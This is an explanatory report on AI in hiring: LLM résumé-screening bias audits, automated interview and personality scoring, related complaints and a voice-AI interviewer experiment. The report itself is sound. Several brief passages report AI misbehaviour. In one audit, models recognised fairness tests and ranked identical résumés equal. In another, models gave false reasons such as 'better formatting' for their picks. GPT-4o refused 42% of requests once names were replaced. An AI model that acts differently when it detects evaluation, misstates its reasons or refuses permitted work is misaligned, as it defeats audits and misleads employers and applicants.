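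Gao and colleagues say that GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap exceeds the human one, which they put at 1.6 points within the same employer. The model's gap is practically equal to the headline human figure of 2.1 points from the same experiment. In relative terms it is much smaller than the human gap, because the model passed nine out of ten applicants. It rejected about 10% of those with Black names and 8% of those with white names, so the ratio of their pass rates was about 0.98. But an employer is unlikely to pay for a screen that passes nearly everyone. Only Claude 3 Haiku's gender result falls below the four-fifths threshold in the table. It passed roughly 28% of women and 22% of men, a ratio of 0.79.

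Gao and colleagues describe a reversal "across model generations", but their evidence only partly supports this, because GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023. They suggest that the later training developers use to make models behave acceptably first pushed the models past neutrality and then back towards it. The results for the four OpenAI (GPT) models fit that explanation, but the experiment compares finished models, so it can't show why they differ.

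The prompt gave the firm, job title, location and date but no list of duties, so the models had little to judge a candidate against. This may be why their pass rates for the same applicants range from 13% to 91%. GPT-oss-120b passed 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, though the prompt was the same. The paper doesn't explain this 32-point difference, which is far larger than any gap between groups in the table.

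### Earlier audits pointed in every direction

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) sorts eight earlier audits, mostly of hiring, by method and result. Two found that models favoured women and minorities, four found the opposite and two were mixed. The age of the models explains some of the disagreement. Two of the four audits that found a penalty for women and minorities tested only GPT-3.5, the model that favours white names in Gao and colleagues' results. But one of the two that found an advantage for them tested Claude 2.0, also a 2023 model, so not every model of that period favoured white men.

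Other early results came from embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job advert. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wilson and Caliskan tested three of these models in 2024 and found that they favoured female-associated names in 11.1% of cases. It also describes a 2025 study by An and others in which a language model scored about 361,000 résumés. Women got higher scores and Black men got lower ones. An audit of race alone or gender alone could easily miss this pattern.

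In some audits, the direction of the bias also depends on whether the question is about hiring or pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested models from the time of GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2. Across all of them, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, yet most of the models offered women lower pay. Lukk notes the same split in a 2024 study by Nghiem and others, in which models chose women more often from a set of candidates but gave them lower salaries when considering one candidate at a time.

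To examine pay more closely, Keita and colleagues took 2,484 realistic résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

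The female versions also described the candidate with words such as "empathetic" and the male ones with words such as "decisive", since people often describe women and men this way. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the name, the researchers crossed the two on 300 résumés, so that some had a man's name with "female" wording and others a woman's name with "male" wording. The "male" wording raised the salary in all eight combinations of four models and two roles. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four. For GPT-4o-mini they had no significant effect in either role, so its pay gap seems to come mostly from the adjectives. GPT-4o-mini favoured women in the yes-or-no test that Gao and colleagues ran, which would seem to contradict the pay gap if one compared only the headline results.

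### How the question is put

An employer can ask a language model for a yes or no on an applicant, a score, a check of each qualification, or a comparison with other applicants. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, compared six ways of asking. They wrote a résumé for each of 14 jobs in India that exactly met the job's requirements, then made 14 variants of each by removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, judged all 210 résumés 20 times.

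The order of the résumés had a large effect. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first. With four résumés, the best one was picked most often when it came last.

Changing the name affected scores much less. Roy and colleagues tested 400 first names associated with five ethnic groups in the United States and found 29 significant differences between groups in Nemotron-3-Ultra's scores, but none in the other three models' scores. For the same surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names. In a separate test with Indian surnames, the researchers found no significant overall difference between surnames from legally protected castes and other surnames. Scores for individual pairs of names could still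 differ widely. After the researchers removed two qualifications from a software résumé, GPT-OSS-120B gave it 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". Other pairs differed in the opposite direction, so the average gap was close to zero.

The direction of bias can also depend on whether a model sees one candidate or several. Lukk gave 14 models invented requests for financial help. The models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time, but placed some of these groups lower when ranking requests side by side. The differences were small, and the study concerned charity rather than hiring.

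The wording of the job advert matters too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six open-weight models with differently worded adverts. "Agentic" language, which stresses drive and leadership, lowered the scores of female candidates, and "communal" language partly reversed this. Wording that hints at exclusion substantially lowered the scores of non-white candidates. But the main cause was an explicit label of the candidate's group, which real résumés rarely contain.

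In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. On average, résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher than those with men's names on a scale from 1 to 10. An instruction in Japanese to disregard the name and gender made no meaningful difference, but removing the name almost eliminated the gap. However, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests once a privacy filter had replaced the names with a placeholder.

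Results also sometimes vary with the job. In the Japanese study, the advantage for women was similar in finance and healthcare. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, forced models to choose between equally qualified candidates and found that most models chose white men least often. But for a sales job that required German, the gap was smaller or reversed, probably because a model can connect a language requirement with a candidate's presumed background. An audit of software engineers wouldn't reveal this effect.

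### When the design of the test matters as much as the name

Audits differ in models, résumés, names and questions all at once, so comparing their results can't show which difference matters. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, held most of these constant. They gave each of 12 invented job applicants 40 names that signalled race and sex, and tested them on five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 5, gave each a yes or no, and ranked them in groups of four. The researchers did the same for loans and emergency patients, and chose their main test before collecting any data.

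None of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. On the yes-or-no question about hiring, the racial gap was 0.2 points on a pass rate of 56%, which chance could easily produce. Applicants with Black names scored about 0.05 points out of 5 higher, a difference that was not significant but ran in the same direction as in other recent audits. Gao and colleagues, who also tested Qwen3.5-397B, measured a gap of one point in favour of Black names. Both results can be right, because Vohra and Ravikiran pooled five models and used different résumés and prompts.

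Being listed first of four candidates raised an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions on average, about twice the largest effect of any group in the same rankings. The data are too noisy to prove that order mattered more than race, but it mattered at least about as much. Roy and colleagues found the opposite order effect, with the last résumé doing best, so an employer can't correct for order with a fixed adjustment. It can run each comparison in several orders and average the results, which costs more.

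Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether models detect that they are being tested. They showed each model four copies of the same résumé under different names, and it ranked the copies equal every time. The models also ranked copies equal when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the equal rankings don't establish that the models are fair. When the researchers asked what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Because such a test can't show how a model treats applicants who differ, the researchers built disguised versions with résumés of unequal quality, in which each race appeared equally often at each quality level. With these versions, only 2% of the models' open-ended answers mentioned a fairness test.

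The researchers tested whether their method could detect bias by adding some to rankings of emergency patients. They measured an added gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48 but couldn't reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less, so they can conclude only that any bias in these models is small. When they reworded the instructions, applicants with Black names seemed to do much worse, by 0.32 points, but the researchers found that they had accidentally given the groups different résumés. On the same résumés, the effect was 0.01. If a vendor or employer made such a mistake in its own audit, outsiders might not notice.

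### What a clean audit leaves open

These researchers tested general-purpose models with prompts they wrote themselves. A vendor's product may hide names from the model or combine its score with fixed rules and other models, and either step could shrink or widen a gap between names. An audit of a model on its own is therefore weak evidence about any vendor's product, including the Workday software that is the subject of a lawsuit. It is better evidence about what happens when a manager pastes résumés into a chatbot. In either case, a person may correct the output or follow it.

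A name is also only a rough signal of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan asked people in Chicago what race they associated with each name and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are common among African Americans but which many people didn't recognise as such. They also considered whether names might suggest social class instead of race, and found little evidence of this. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of how models summarise résumés, uses its group labels only as shorthand for what names signal. Keita and colleagues asked four models to guess each applicant's group from the full profile. The models guessed the intended group at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants, but only 8% of the time for white applicants, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. In such an audit, the models may therefore be treating white applicants as people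 whose group isn't stated.

Tests that change only the name on a résumé miss many other kinds of discrimination. Earlier work that Keita and colleagues summarise found that GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it listed awards connected with disability, and that models suggested less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English. An employer that deletes names from résumés leaves these clues in place.

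A small average gap can also be harmful. Suppose an employer uses scores like those in the Japanese study, where women had an advantage of 0.16 points, and the scores of equally qualified men and women follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If the employer interviews the top tenth, about 11.5% of the women and 8.7% of the men will get an interview, an impact ratio of 0.76, which is below the four-fifths threshold. If it interviewed the top half, the ratio would be 0.88. The same bias creates a larger disparity when the employer selects a smaller share of applicants, and most job adverts attract far more applicants than there are interviews.

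### Whether the screen finds the better candidate

A model that picked candidates at random would treat every name alike, so Castleman and colleagues asked how often a model prefers the better of two candidates. Records of past hiring can't settle this because they contain recruiters' mistakes, so the researchers wrote résumés whose relative quality was known. For each of 186 job adverts, they wrote a résumé that met exactly the requirements, a weaker copy missing one, two or three required qualifications, and a stronger copy with preferred qualifications added. Each model could choose either résumé in a pair or neither.

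The table shows how often models chose the stronger candidate. Each range covers two sets of résumés, one written by Claude and one by Gemini.

| Model | Résumés differ in one qualification | Résumés differ in three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

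Choosing at random would score 50%. In most of the errors, the model refused to choose, which is less harmful if a person then looks at both résumés. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which chose the weaker candidate in about two-thirds of its errors. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer and larger ones generally did better, so current models would probably score higher.

When two candidates had the same qualifications, most models gave the right answer, "neither", less than 90% of the time, and less often still when a résumé stated the applicant's group through an award or a membership. In those cases models wrongly chose white men 14% of the time and members of the other groups 24% of the time on average. Some of their reasons were false, such as "better formatting" when both résumés were formatted alike. GPT-5 did well on both counts, while Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at spotting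 the stronger candidate but chose between equal candidates less evenly.

These pairs are easier to judge than real applicants, one of whom may have more experience and the other a better degree. When the researchers used anonymised real résumés from an online forum, the rate of correct choices fell by nine percentage points on average. The intended answer can also be disputed. Roy and colleagues, who used a similar method, asked 15 experts to compare pairs of résumés, and the experts agreed with the intended order in about 80% of their judgments.

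In the newer models they tested, the form of the question affected accuracy as well as bias. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from the résumés, every model gave lower scores out of 100 for at least 13 of the 14 jobs. But when asked a yes-or-no question, Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlisted the weaker candidate less often for only two of the 14 jobs. MiniMax-M3 lowered a software engineer's average score from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lacked three requirements, including database skills, but still shortlisted the candidate every time.

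Scores from different models aren't interchangeable either. The cut-off that best matched a model's own yes-or-no answers was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If Ruth's insurer kept rejecting everyone who scored below 60 but changed models, it could reject different people.

Both studies test whether a model detects qualifications that the employer has listed, but they can't show whether those qualifications lead to good work, because the applicants are invented and never do the job. Testing that would require the criterion-related evidence that the Uniform Guidelines describe. An insurer could start to collect it by storing each applicant's score and comparing the scores of the people it hires with their later performance.

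## Do automated interviews and personality scores measure what they claim to?

Suppose Ruth gets past the résumé screen and the insurer emails her a link to an automated interview. She records answers to a dozen questions on her laptop, and a few days later the recruiter sees a number beside her name for "communication" or "fit". The résumé screen used facts that Ruth chose to write down, but the interview software infers these qualities from how she talks, and some products have also used how she looks.

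*Employers are Using AI to Interview You* (Mearian, 2025) reports a survey in which 21% of American organisations said they used generative AI to conduct at least their first interviews. TestGorilla, which sells pre-employment tests, ran the survey, so the sample may lean towards employers that already like such tools.

### From a recording to a rating

In an asynchronous interview, the applicant records answers to preset questions with no interviewer present. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) describe this format as replacing face-to-face interviews. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), which concerns the vendor HireVue, describes how such a recording can become a score.

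The platform plays or displays a question, gives the applicant time to prepare and records her answer. Errors can enter at this stage, before any AI is involved. A bad microphone can distort the recording, and the applicant may answer differently if she only half heard the question.

Speech recognition software then turns the recording into text. Researchers usually measure its accuracy by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The complaint cites a 2024 study by Zhao and others in which several systems got about every other word wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. That was ten times the error rate for other people, which implies about one error in 20 words for them. If errors fell on words at random, a ten-word sentence would be transcribed correctly about 60% of the time at the lower rate, but only about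 once in a thousand times at the higher rate. The complaint also cites research in which commercial systems did significantly worse with Black, Latino and Indigenous speakers than with white speakers. The complaint gives no error rate for HireVue's own transcripts.

Next, software interprets the answer. Some products measure features such as word choice, pitch or facial movement, and others ask a language model to judge the transcript. Either method can reward something irrelevant to the job. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, warns that a fluent automated conversation can still reward a communication style unrelated to job performance.

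The last step turns the interpretation into a rating. A model may have learned from the records of past employees, and it then reproduces any errors or bias in their labels. Or it may compare the applicant with an ideal candidate whose traits the employer picked from a menu, and the score is then no better than the hiring manager's guess about which personality suits a claims analyst.

Each step treats the previous step's output as correct. If Ruth says she wouldn't approve a suspicious claim but the transcript reads "would", a later model may give her a lower score for judgment, which is reasonable given the text. A recruiter who sees only the rating can't tell whether a low score comes from a poor answer or a transcription error.

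### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a person scores when nothing relevant has changed. Validity is how closely the score is related to job performance. Outsiders mostly test these products for reliability, because that only requires one person to take the assessment twice. Testing validity requires records of how people performed after they were hired, which outsiders rarely have.

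In the standard theory, a score is a person's true score plus error, and reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between people. Testers usually estimate it by scoring the same people twice and correlating the results. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) uses a common benchmark in which a reliability of 0.80 is enough for comparing groups, but a test used to make decisions about individuals needs at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95.

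To see why, suppose that applicants' interview scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, Ruth's true score is 72 and the insurer rejects everyone below 70. The typical error in one score is:

standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

| Reliability | Typical error | Chance that Ruth scores below 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.5 points | 33% |
| 0.90 | 3.2 points | 26% |
| 0.95 | 2.2 points | 19% |

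Ruth deserves to pass in every row, and even the best test in the table rejects her about one time in five.

Low reliability also limits validity. The correlation between a score and job performance can't be higher than the square root of the score's reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.5 can't have a correlation above about 0.71. But high reliability doesn't guarantee validity. Ruth's height is irrelevant to how well she assesses claims, even though a tape measure would give nearly the same result every time.

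### Glasses, bookcases and answers in German

In February 2021 the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk published a test of Retorio, a German product that used video to rate applicants on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, the journalists filmed an actress with different clothes, hair and accessories. The software rated her as less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. *Danke for the Interview* reports that pictures and bookcases in the background also changed the scores.

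In response, Retorio compared its software to a normal job interview. Its co-founder Christoph Hohenberger said he wasn't aware of the specifics of the journalists' methods, and that Retorio was a tool to assist people, "not an automatic filter". A human interviewer may also be swayed by a bookcase, but employers buy the software partly to avoid such bias. One customer, Mark Gray, said he had adopted Retorio to reduce the bias that develops when hiring managers make small talk.

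Attributing the change in score to the glasses also requires knowing how much the score varies between two takes in which the actress changes nothing. If it varies very little, the glasses matter. If it varies a lot, the score is unreliable for some other reason, which is no better for the applicant.

Later in 2021, reporters ran a cruder test on two other products, described in MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*. The reporters posted a fake job for an office administrator and researcher, and one of them, Hilke Schellmann, applied. Curious Thing, which interviewed by phone, gave her 8.5 out of 9 for English competency after an ordinary interview. She then twice answered the same questions by reading aloud the German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics, and both times the software gave her 6 out of 9 for English competency, although she had spoken no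 English.

MyInterview, which analysed video answers, rated the same German reading as a 73% match for the job, which put her in the top half of the people the reporters had asked to apply. Its transcript had turned the German into nonsensical English, beginning "So humidity is desk a beat-up." Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with MyInterview, said the algorithm had drawn her personality traits from her voice rather than the content of her answers. Fred Oswald, a professor of organisational psychology at Rice University, replied that intonation isn't a reliable sign of personality and that employers can't use it for hiring. Han Xu, co-founder of Curious Thing, said nobody had tested its system in German before and called the result an "extremely valuable data point".

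No real applicant for an English-speaking job would answer in German, so the test doesn't give an error rate for ordinary candidates. But the software had no check for speech it couldn't recognize, and it returned a plausible score anyway. An applicant with a strong accent might get a score produced in the same way, and the recruiter would see nothing odd.

### The same résumé in another file format

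Rhea and colleagues at New York University, including Schellmann, ran a more systematic audit of two products that predict personality from text, Humantic AI and Crystal. Both take a résumé or a LinkedIn profile and return scores for the four DiSC traits: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Humantic AI also returns Big Five scores. Employers can compare applicants with an ideal profile and rank them. DiSC's publisher says on its website that it does not recommend the scores for pre-employment screening.

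The researchers collected material from 94 graduate students, of whom 89 supplied a résumé and 92 a LinkedIn address. They then changed things that shouldn't matter and checked whether the scores changed. The vendors let employers rank people scored from different sources on one list, so the researchers inferred that each vendor assumed the source doesn't affect the score.

Both products gave the same person substantially different personality scores depending on whether the input was a résumé or a LinkedIn profile. Crystal also often scored the same résumé differently as a PDF than as plain text. Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product was a valid testing instrument.

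They also found that when a résumé contained both a LinkedIn address and an email address, Humantic AI linked the two and used the LinkedIn profile from then on. The researchers tested this with their own accounts by submitting a résumé that was blank except for the email address. Humantic AI returned the same personality score as before, along with details such as names and photos that appeared only on LinkedIn. An employer might therefore think it was scoring Ruth's résumé when it was scoring a LinkedIn profile she hadn't updated for years.

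Crystal's scores for its four traits always add up to 100%, so a person can score higher on steadiness only by scoring lower on another trait. Each score shows how strong a trait is relative to the person's other traits, so an employer that ranks applicants by steadiness and keeps the top 25 can't tell whether one applicant is steadier than another.

Humantic AI advertised accuracy of 80% to 100% and Crystal advertised 80%, but neither published how it had measured this. The audit didn't test accuracy, since nobody knew the students' true personalities. The sample was also narrow, with an average age of 26 and only 3% Black participants. People who resemble each other are harder to rank consistently, so the correlations might be higher in a more varied pool, but the narrow sample doesn't explain why the file format should matter. The audit covers the versions on sale at the time, and either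 company may have changed its product since.

Doubts about personality scores are much older than the software. A review published in 1965 found little evidence that personality tests predicted job performance, and several later surveys agreed. Psychologists became more accepting of the tests after the Big Five model spread in the 1990s, though some still call their validity disappointingly low. Even if either product gave perfectly consistent scores, there would still be doubts about how well those scores predict job performance.

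### What the vendors changed

HireVue made the best-known change when it stopped using applicants' facial expressions in its assessments. EPIC, an American privacy group, had complained about the assessments to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, in 2019. According to EPIC (2021), HireVue claimed to measure "cognitive ability" and "emotional intelligence" with tools that EPIC considered unproven, invasive and prone to bias. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* reports that HireVue made the change in March 2020 and announced it the following January.

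HireVue gave a technical explanation. On the company's blog, Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, wrote that for most jobs visual analysis correlated far less with performance than other parts of the assessment did, and that it added little once software could analyse language well. EPIC emphasised its own complaint and noted that HireVue had acknowledged the public outcry. Both the complaint and the outcry may have influenced the company. By HireVue's account, though, some applicants had been judged partly on a signal that contributed very little.

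The same announcement publicised an audit that HireVue had hired Cathy O'Neil's firm to carry out. O'Neil's book told the story of Kyle Behm. The firm examined one assessment for early-career candidates and concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". This finding about bias doesn't establish that the scores predict good work. Without facial analysis, the score also depends more on the candidate's words, so errors in the transcript matter more.

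Retorio now presents itself mainly as a coaching platform, although its website still describes using its software for pre-screening. The company says it checks its data for systematic bias and includes only factors within the applicant's control. Those factors could still include a bookcase in the background, since an applicant can move it. Retorio's *Template external applicant*, a letter for employers to send to candidates, compares the AI to a colleague who "is not influenced by your gender, skin color or dialect".

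### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

On 19 March 2025 the ACLU, its Colorado branch, the legal group Public Justice and the law firm Eisenberg & Baum filed a complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC against HireVue and Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax. Their client, called D.K. in the complaint, is a Pawnee woman who is Deaf, uses American Sign Language and speaks English with a deaf accent. The following account comes from the complaint, and no agency or court has tested it.

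D.K. began seasonal work at Intuit in late 2019, helping customers with their taxes. From 2021 she led and advised a team of about 400 people doing the same work. She earned a bonus every year. In her first year she had one oddly low score, from software that checked how closely staff followed a script on calls. She and her manager worked out that the software wasn't recognising her speech. Intuit told her nothing could be done about the measure and moved her from phone calls to text chat.

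In 2023 she joined Intuit's accessibility team and warned its chair that HireVue's video interviews might exclude disabled applicants. She never heard of any change. In spring 2024, with her manager's encouragement, she applied for promotion to seasonal manager, and in June Intuit invited her to a HireVue interview. She asked for a human captioner. Intuit replied that HireVue had subtitles she could turn on, but there was no such option when she started the interview. She relied on her browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes, especially with complicated words. The assessment took about three hours and included around a dozen video questions, mostly about how she would handle management problems.

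Intuit rejected her by automated message in August. In September she received a feedback email advising her to answer questions more briefly and plainly, vary how she spoke to different people and "practice active listening". She asked for her personnel file in October and, by the time of the complaint, had received very little of it.

The complaint argues that HireVue's speech recognition probably garbled her answers and that a model then scored the garbled text. It also alleges that Intuit failed to provide a reasonable accommodation and that the technology disadvantages deaf people and Indigenous speakers of English.

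HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit" and was based on a wrong assumption about the technology, because "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." Intuit also called the allegations entirely without merit and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

If Friedman is right, no model scored D.K.'s answers and much of the argument about speech recognition fails. The complaint's evidence of automated scoring is indirect. It shows that HireVue's platform can score interviews automatically, and it cites the return address and generic wording of the feedback as evidence that the platform did so here. A person could have written the same advice. The captioning claim doesn't depend on how the interview was scored, since it concerns whether D.K. could follow the questions. Neither agency appears to have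 announced a finding by early December 2026.

In a newer complaint, the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department in October 2026 to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells an assessment called Emotify. Candidates match facial expressions to emotions, and the company presents the result as a measure of emotional intelligence. The ACLU alleges that the task closely mirrors diagnostic tests for autism and may screen out autistic people who could do the job. It raises similar concerns about Criteria's personality tests and AI video interviews. The ACLU's announcement includes no response from the company.

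### An AI that asks the questions and people who judge the answers

The best evidence in favour of automated interviews comes from an experiment in which the AI did no scoring. Jabarian and Henkel (2025, *Voice AI in Firms*) ran it with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires call-centre staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025 they randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

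The AI agent, called Anna, followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask its own follow-up questions. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Applicants then took a standard test of English and reasoning. A recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to make an offer. The experiment therefore tests whether software can gather useful information, not whether it can rate people.

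In a survey, 61% of the firm's recruiters expected the AI's interviews to be worse. The table shows outcomes for the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a person or to the AI. The last row comes from dividing the paper's counts.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
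| Of those who started, still employed after one month | 82% | 82% |

Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start and 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. With groups this large, chance would produce such differences less than once in a thousand times. But people who started were equally likely to stay for a month whether the AI or a human had interviewed them (last row). The 17% gain came entirely from more offers and from more of the people who accepted turning up and passing the remaining checks. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a 6% gain in retention among people who had started work, but in the paper that figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer.

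Jabarian and Henkel think the AI collected better information. It covered at least ten of the interview guide's 14 topics in half of its interviews, while recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. The AI's interviews also had more of the kind of back-and-forth that was associated with job offers when recruiters did the interviewing.

The recruiters' behaviour complicates this. They knew which interviews the AI had conducted, because one group of recruiters' decisions was based on their own interviews and the other on the AI's. On a three-point scale they gave the AI's interviews 2.01 on average and their own 1.90, yet they relied less on the AI's interviews when making offers. In the walk-in offices, an interview that was better by one standard deviation raised the chance of an offer by about nine percentage points when the recruiter had conducted it and by about four when the AI had. If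 the recruiters had simply been more lenient towards the AI's candidates, more of those who accepted would probably have dropped out before starting, but fewer did. Speed may also have helped, because the AI could call at once and applicants often apply to several recruiters at the same time, though some of the time saved was then lost in waiting for recruiters to review the interviews.

A month is a short time to judge a hire. In a revised version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of workers hired through AI interviews, and attribute the gains to interviews that were more consistent across applicants. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study was complete. He cautions that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles. A claims analyst's job may not fit that description.

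Applicants seemed to accept the AI interviewer. Of those who could choose, 78% picked it, perhaps because they could do the interview whenever they liked. Those who chose it had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a person. In a follow-up survey, applicants the firm assigned to the AI rated their interviews about as fair as those assigned to a recruiter did, though they found the conversation less natural.

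The main result on differences between groups is about perception. In the same survey, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI felt that the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a recruiter. Only 14% of the people surveyed responded, and the comparison rests on 62 reports in one group and 22 in the other. The difference favours the AI and is plausible, since applicants may meet a rude or prejudiced recruiter. But it doesn't show whether men and women with the same ability had more equal chances of an offer when the AI interviewed them.

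Average results can hide a problem that affects few people. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical difficulties in 7% of cases. A firm filling thousands of call-centre jobs can easily tolerate these problems. But if the failures mainly affected people with speech disabilities or unfamiliar accents, those applicants could do worse even while the overall offer rate rose. To find out, an employer would have to compare transcripts with recordings separately for each group.

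## What happens when software assigns projects, tasks and shifts?

Suppose the insurer hires Ruth after all. It then has to decide which claims she handles, whether she joins the team redesigning its fraud checks, and who works on Saturday. A manager can decide from memory, or software can recommend people for the work or assign it directly. In offices, such software mostly compares employees' skills with a project's needs. Some delivery platforms have ranked workers on their past behaviour and let the highest-ranked choose their shifts first.

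### Matching employees to projects

Some large companies run an internal market for projects, where project leaders post work and employees browse the list or receive suggestions. The software varies a lot, according to *AI Can Power an Internal Talent Marketplace*, a guide from The Conference Board, a business research group. Some products only alert employees to vacancies, while others recommend temporary projects, secondments and "stretch assignments", which are tasks a little beyond what the employee has done before.

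The more advanced products first build a skills profile of each employee from structured data, such as job titles and training records, and free text, such as a résumé. They also infer skills that the employee may never have listed. The software then compares the profile with the project's requirements and returns a match score. In a simplified version, the fraud project needs three skills, and the leader gives each a weight. The software rates each employee's strength in each skill, as an estimate from 0 to 1.

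| Skill | Weight | Ruth | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud analysis | 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Data modelling | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Presenting to clients | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Match score (weighted average) | | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The colleague comes first. But perhaps Ruth spent three years explaining decisions to policyholders in her last job, and the software missed the skill because her résumé called it "handling appeals". With 0.6 for presenting, she would have scored 0.72 and come first. She will probably never find out, because a project leader who invites the top match has no reason to tell the second.

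These errors can affect some groups more than others, because people with sparse profiles lose out, as they do on online job platforms. A parent returning from a year's leave may have the same skills as before but less recent work on record.

### How an assignment becomes a rating

Assignments matter because they produce the record that managers later rate. An analyst who spends the year on routine claims has little to show a promotion committee, however well she handles them, while one on the fraud project works in front of senior managers and can point to a result.

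Take 100 men and 100 women who are equally good at their jobs, and a matching tool that puts 50 of the men but only 30 of the women on visible projects. Managers are unbiased, but they notice good work more easily on those projects, so they give a high rating to 40% of the people on them and 20% of everybody else:

Men: 50 × 0.4 + 50 × 0.2 = 30 high ratings

Women: 30 × 0.4 + 70 × 0.2 = 26 high ratings

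The impact ratio is 0.87, which is above the four-fifths threshold. An audit of the managers would find that they gave men and women identical ratings on the same kind of project. The disadvantage arose earlier, when the tool assigned the projects.

Now suppose the company fixes the tool, so that in the second year it treats men and women with the same record alike. The tool still gives weight to experience, assigning a visible project to 60% of those who had one the year before and 20% of those who didn't. The gap narrows, with 40 men and 32 women getting one. But 30 men and only 18 women have now had two visible projects. If the promotion committee looks for two, women pass at 0.6 times the men's rate because of a bias that the company has already removed. Early projects may also influence a manager's view of an employee's potential, which many companies rate separately.

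Scores can also affect assignments. According to D.K., a low score from Intuit's call software led to her move from phone calls to text chat.

### What vendors promise

Eightfold's product page *Project marketplace* promises to match people and projects "without bias". Schreiber-Shearer's *How to mitigate bias and break down barriers with a talent marketplace*, on the website of the vendor Gloat, says the newest workplace technology "takes bias out of the equation". The article later warns that names and zip codes could skew the matches if a company feeds them into the algorithm. The result therefore depends on the data and the design, and deleting names and zip codes would still leave other proxies in an employee's record.

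In Gloat's article, Schreiber-Shearer recommends software that uses several matching methods at once and also suggests some candidates the original model would have passed over. The software then learns from how managers respond to these candidates. This design addresses a problem these tools share with hiring models, the lack of any record of how the people passed over would have done. It could bring overlooked people to a manager's attention, but if managers turn them down out of prejudice, the software will learn to stop suggesting them.

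Schreiber-Shearer also says companies should treat the matches as recommendations and let people decide. That is sensible, but it makes "without bias" harder to promise, since the vendor doesn't control whom the manager picks.

Neither vendor's page gives figures on which groups are recommended for projects or cites an independent study of who gets them. The Conference Board advises companies to investigate vendors' claims before buying. An employer with such a market could check those claims against its own records. It would count what share of each group the software recommended, what share managers invited and what share joined a project, then calculate an impact ratio for each step. It would also have to check which projects people joined, because even if women and men joined at the same rate, women might be getting the note-taking and men the presentations.

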